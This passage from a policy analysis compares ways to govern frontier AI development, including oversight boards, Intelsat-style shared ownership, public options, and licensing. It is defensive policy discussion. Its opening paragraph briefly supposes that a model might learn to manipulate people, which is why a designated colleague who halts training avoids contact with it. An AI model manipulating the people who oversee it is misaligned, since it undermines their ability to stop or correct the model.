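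Any engineer could also halt a training run at once by contacting a designated colleague, who would not interact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have to justify the halt to the project's auditors within an hour, and the board would decide whether a long pause should continue. The engineers who objected to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger had no power to stop it. Toyota gives its factory workers the power to stop the production line, and airlines began training junior crew to challenge their captains after several fatal accidents in the 1970s.

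Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to an independent panel, through a representative if they wanted to stay anonymous. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar procedure. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage but have no part in deciding how to respond, so it would have less reason to play the risk down. A special inspector general could check whether everyone followed the rules.

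The board's authority would cover only technical safety. It could stop an unreliable weapon but not a reliable system for spying on citizens, and Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power to other work. Hastings-Woodhouse also accepts that nobody may know how to make a convincing safety case for much more advanced models, so the rules would probably lead to long pauses. An impatient president might then try to replace the board. The board's closest model is the five-member commission that runs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where President Trump dismissed a commissioner in June 2025.

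### Sharing ownership with other countries

A president would find it harder to change a treaty than to change a domestic board. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies shared control of a global satellite network. The Americans had the technology to build it alone, but they wanted to win over developing countries and to prevent an AT&T monopoly. Intelsat began in 1964 with the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia as members. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up, managed the system and bought the satellites from competing manufacturers.

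Members voted in proportion to their expected use. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members could not agree within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

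Intelsat reached every inhabited continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. A permanent agreement in 1973 limited the United States to 40% of the votes and took management away from COMSAT. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later forced Intelsat to lower its prices in rich countries. Because it had to charge every country the same, poorer countries paid less too. Intelsat's members privatized it in 2001.

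Intelsat is good evidence that countries can share a valuable monopoly and later allow competition. It is weaker evidence about who should control a model's behaviour, because a model composes its own answers rather than passing on whatever its users send, as a satellite does.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* adapts the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Nine countries would found the project and pay one or more companies to develop the models. Members would forbid training runs above 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved them. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries.

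Later investors could buy 23% of the project, but any companies among them would get no votes. If companies bought all of it and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, which is enough votes to pass a major decision alone. It would then need the support of five other founders only because of the separate requirement for founders' agreement, which appears in the summary of the plan but not in the draft treaty.

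The founders would also hold separate parts of the encrypted weights, and each could switch off the data centres. Forethought admits that the United States might reject such switches. The proposal's author now has more doubts about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) recommends that any such agreement expire on a fixed date, so that members can write a better one once they understand the technology. The United States lost its majority when Intelsat's members renegotiated their agreement, so a country that led in AI would have a strong reason to delay similar talks.

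Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and private companies. They would buy one generation of chips together, train a trial model, and pay for a larger one only if the trial went well. Licensed companies or public agencies in each country could then receive the weights, adapt the model and sell access. In time the partnership could buy most or all of the best chips, which would draw in private developers without a formal ban.

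Belfield ranks this partnership against private and national projects on seven properties. It comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are Belfield's own judgements. Belfield expects the United States to consult its allies but make the decisions itself, so the allies would have little formal power. They could threaten to leave, but a country that had given up its own frontier development would have little to go back to. Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, and after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb.

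*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China with good researchers and some compute, share the cost of pre-training. Companies in these countries would do the post-training and build products. This would give the world another supplier and protect the members if a foreign government cut off access to its models.

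Money is the main difficulty. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading computing cluster about $20.6 billion. These figures cover one run and one cluster, not a year's work, and Anthropic already spends more than $6.6 billion every six months. In the blueprint's October 2025 data, the G7 countries other than the United States had about 7% as much AI compute as the United States. The blueprint also aims to attract researchers home, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who have already moved to American laboratories.

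### A public option

A government could run its own frontier developer and let private ones compete with it. Users could then switch to the public option if private prices rose, and those who distrusted the state could use a private developer. But the public option might not lower private prices. In *Luck Out or Outpay?*, Mekonnen (2026) studies a profit-seeking monopolist competing with a free public supplier that has too little capacity and allocates its places by lottery. Buyers have to choose between entering the lottery and paying the monopolist.

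In Mekonnen's example, scaled up here to 100 buyers who each want one unit, the monopolist has no running costs and at first charges $4. The government then offers 25 free units.

| Buyers | Most each would pay | Total gain before the public option | Total gain after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 low-value buyers | $1 | None | $8.33 |
| 50 middle-value buyers | $4 | None | $66.67 |
| 25 high-value buyers | $11 | $175 | $91.67 |
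| All buyers | | $175 | $166.67 |

The monopolist could earn $100 by cutting its price to $2 and keeping half of the middle-value buyers, but it earns more by selling only to the high-value buyers. Then 75 people enter the lottery for 25 units, and each has a one-in-three chance. For a high-value buyer that chance is worth a third of $11, or $3.67, so the buyer will pay up to $7.33 to be certain of a unit. The monopolist raises its price to $7.33 and earns $183. The high-value buyers lose more than the low-value and middle-value buyers gain.

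The price rises because a few buyers value the product much more than everyone else does. If buyers' values are spread evenly between $0 and $100, Mekonnen's equations give a private price of

100 × (1 − k) / (N + 1)

dollars, where k is the share of all buyers that the public option can serve and N is the number of private firms. One private firm alone charges $50. A public option that can serve a quarter of buyers lowers this to $37.50, while three more private firms would lower it to $20. With both, the price is $15. Private competition does more than the public option in this example, and Mekonnen finds that it also weakens the firms' incentive to push buyers into the lottery.

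AI users could usually try the public model first and pay a private developer if the public model was full, rather than having to choose one supplier. Mekonnen finds that a monopolist then gains nothing by crowding the public option. The government could also charge for its model instead of running a lottery. The example therefore applies mainly to free services that turn many people away.

Quality is a bigger problem for a public option in AI. Mekonnen assumes that both suppliers sell the same product, but today's public developers are far behind the frontier, and catching up could cost tens of billions of dollars a year. A government could spend much less by running open-weight models for schools and hospitals, though that would do little to lower the price of the best models.

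### Regulated and licensed private firms

If only one developer survived, the government could leave it in private hands and regulate it, including by capping its prices. Forethought also suggests making a leading developer sell its competitors the weights of any older model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more chips. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, competitors could buy weights about a year behind the best. If it only tripled each year, the weights would be about two years behind. Competitors would not have to start from nothing, so the leader would have more reason to fear them. But as long as the leader was the only supplier, it would keep its veto over how the government used frontier AI.

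Minority public stakes would do much less, because a fund that owned 5% of each developer could not set prices or decide who got access. Both would still depend on competition between the developers.

Licensing several firms would give the government more control over dangerous models. In Belfield's version, developers would at first have to notify the government of large training runs. Later they would need its approval before starting a run or releasing a model, and would have to meet security standards. A developer that refused could lose access to advanced chips. To find secret runs, auditors could send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answered too late might be busy with unreported training.

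Licensing would preserve competition, but several firms would still be training powerful models. A critic of Forethought's note compared each new model to a ball drawn from an urn that contains some dangerous ones. If each large training run had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, five developers doing two runs each a year would face a combined annual risk of almost 10%, compared with 2% for a single developer. Davidson replied that one careful developer could also discover how to make AI safe and show the others. A licensing body could reduce the risk by allowing fewer runs, but giving out fewer licences would bring the industry closer to a monopoly.

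### Comparing the designs

The table compares each design with a sole state supplier that has no special rules. Security includes accidents, theft and interruptions. An entry is marked "evidence" if something similar has happened in AI or another industry, "theory" if a model or a clear line of reasoning supports it, and "conjecture" if it is mainly a guess. Several evidence entries rest on a single case.

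| Design | Innovation | Price | Downstream access | Security | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Training Project | Better for products, similar for base models (theory) | Better only if a regulator caps the fee (theory) | Better (theory) | Worse if companies hold the weights (theory) | Better (conjecture) |
| Public laboratory and compute utilities | Slower by design (conjecture) | Better if the utilities compete (theory) | Better only if the laboratory publishes its weights (theory) | Worse if it publishes them (theory) | Slightly better (conjecture) |
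| Safeguards inside a government project | Slower because of pauses (conjecture) | Similar (theory) | Later access to new models (conjecture) | Better against accidents (evidence from aviation) | Better on safety, similar on political misuse (conjecture) |
| Ownership shared with allies | Unclear (conjecture) | Better for poorer countries (evidence from Intelsat) | Better for members' companies (conjecture) | Better against cutoffs, worse against spies (theory) | Better if allies have votes (evidence from Intelsat) |
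| Partnership of bridge powers | Better if it can afford the frontier (conjecture) | Better (theory) | Better (theory) | Better against cutoffs (theory) | Better (conjecture) |
| Public option beside private firms | Better (theory) | Usually better, but a rationed free service can backfire (theory) | Better (theory) | More targets for thieves, but a backup if one supplier fails (theory) | Better (evidence from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon) |
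| Regulated private monopoly | Unclear (evidence from Bell) | Similar (theory) | Better only with strict rules on equal access (evidence from Bell) | Similar (conjecture) | Better against the government, worse against the owners (theory) |
| Minority stakes in several firms | Better (theory) | Better (evidence from today's AI market) | Better (evidence from today's AI market) | Worse without separate security rules (theory) | Better, but with conflicts of interest (conjecture) |
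| Several licensed firms | Better (theory) | Better (evidence from today's AI market) | Better (evidence from today's AI market) | Similar if the inspectors are good (conjecture) | Better (evidence from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon) |
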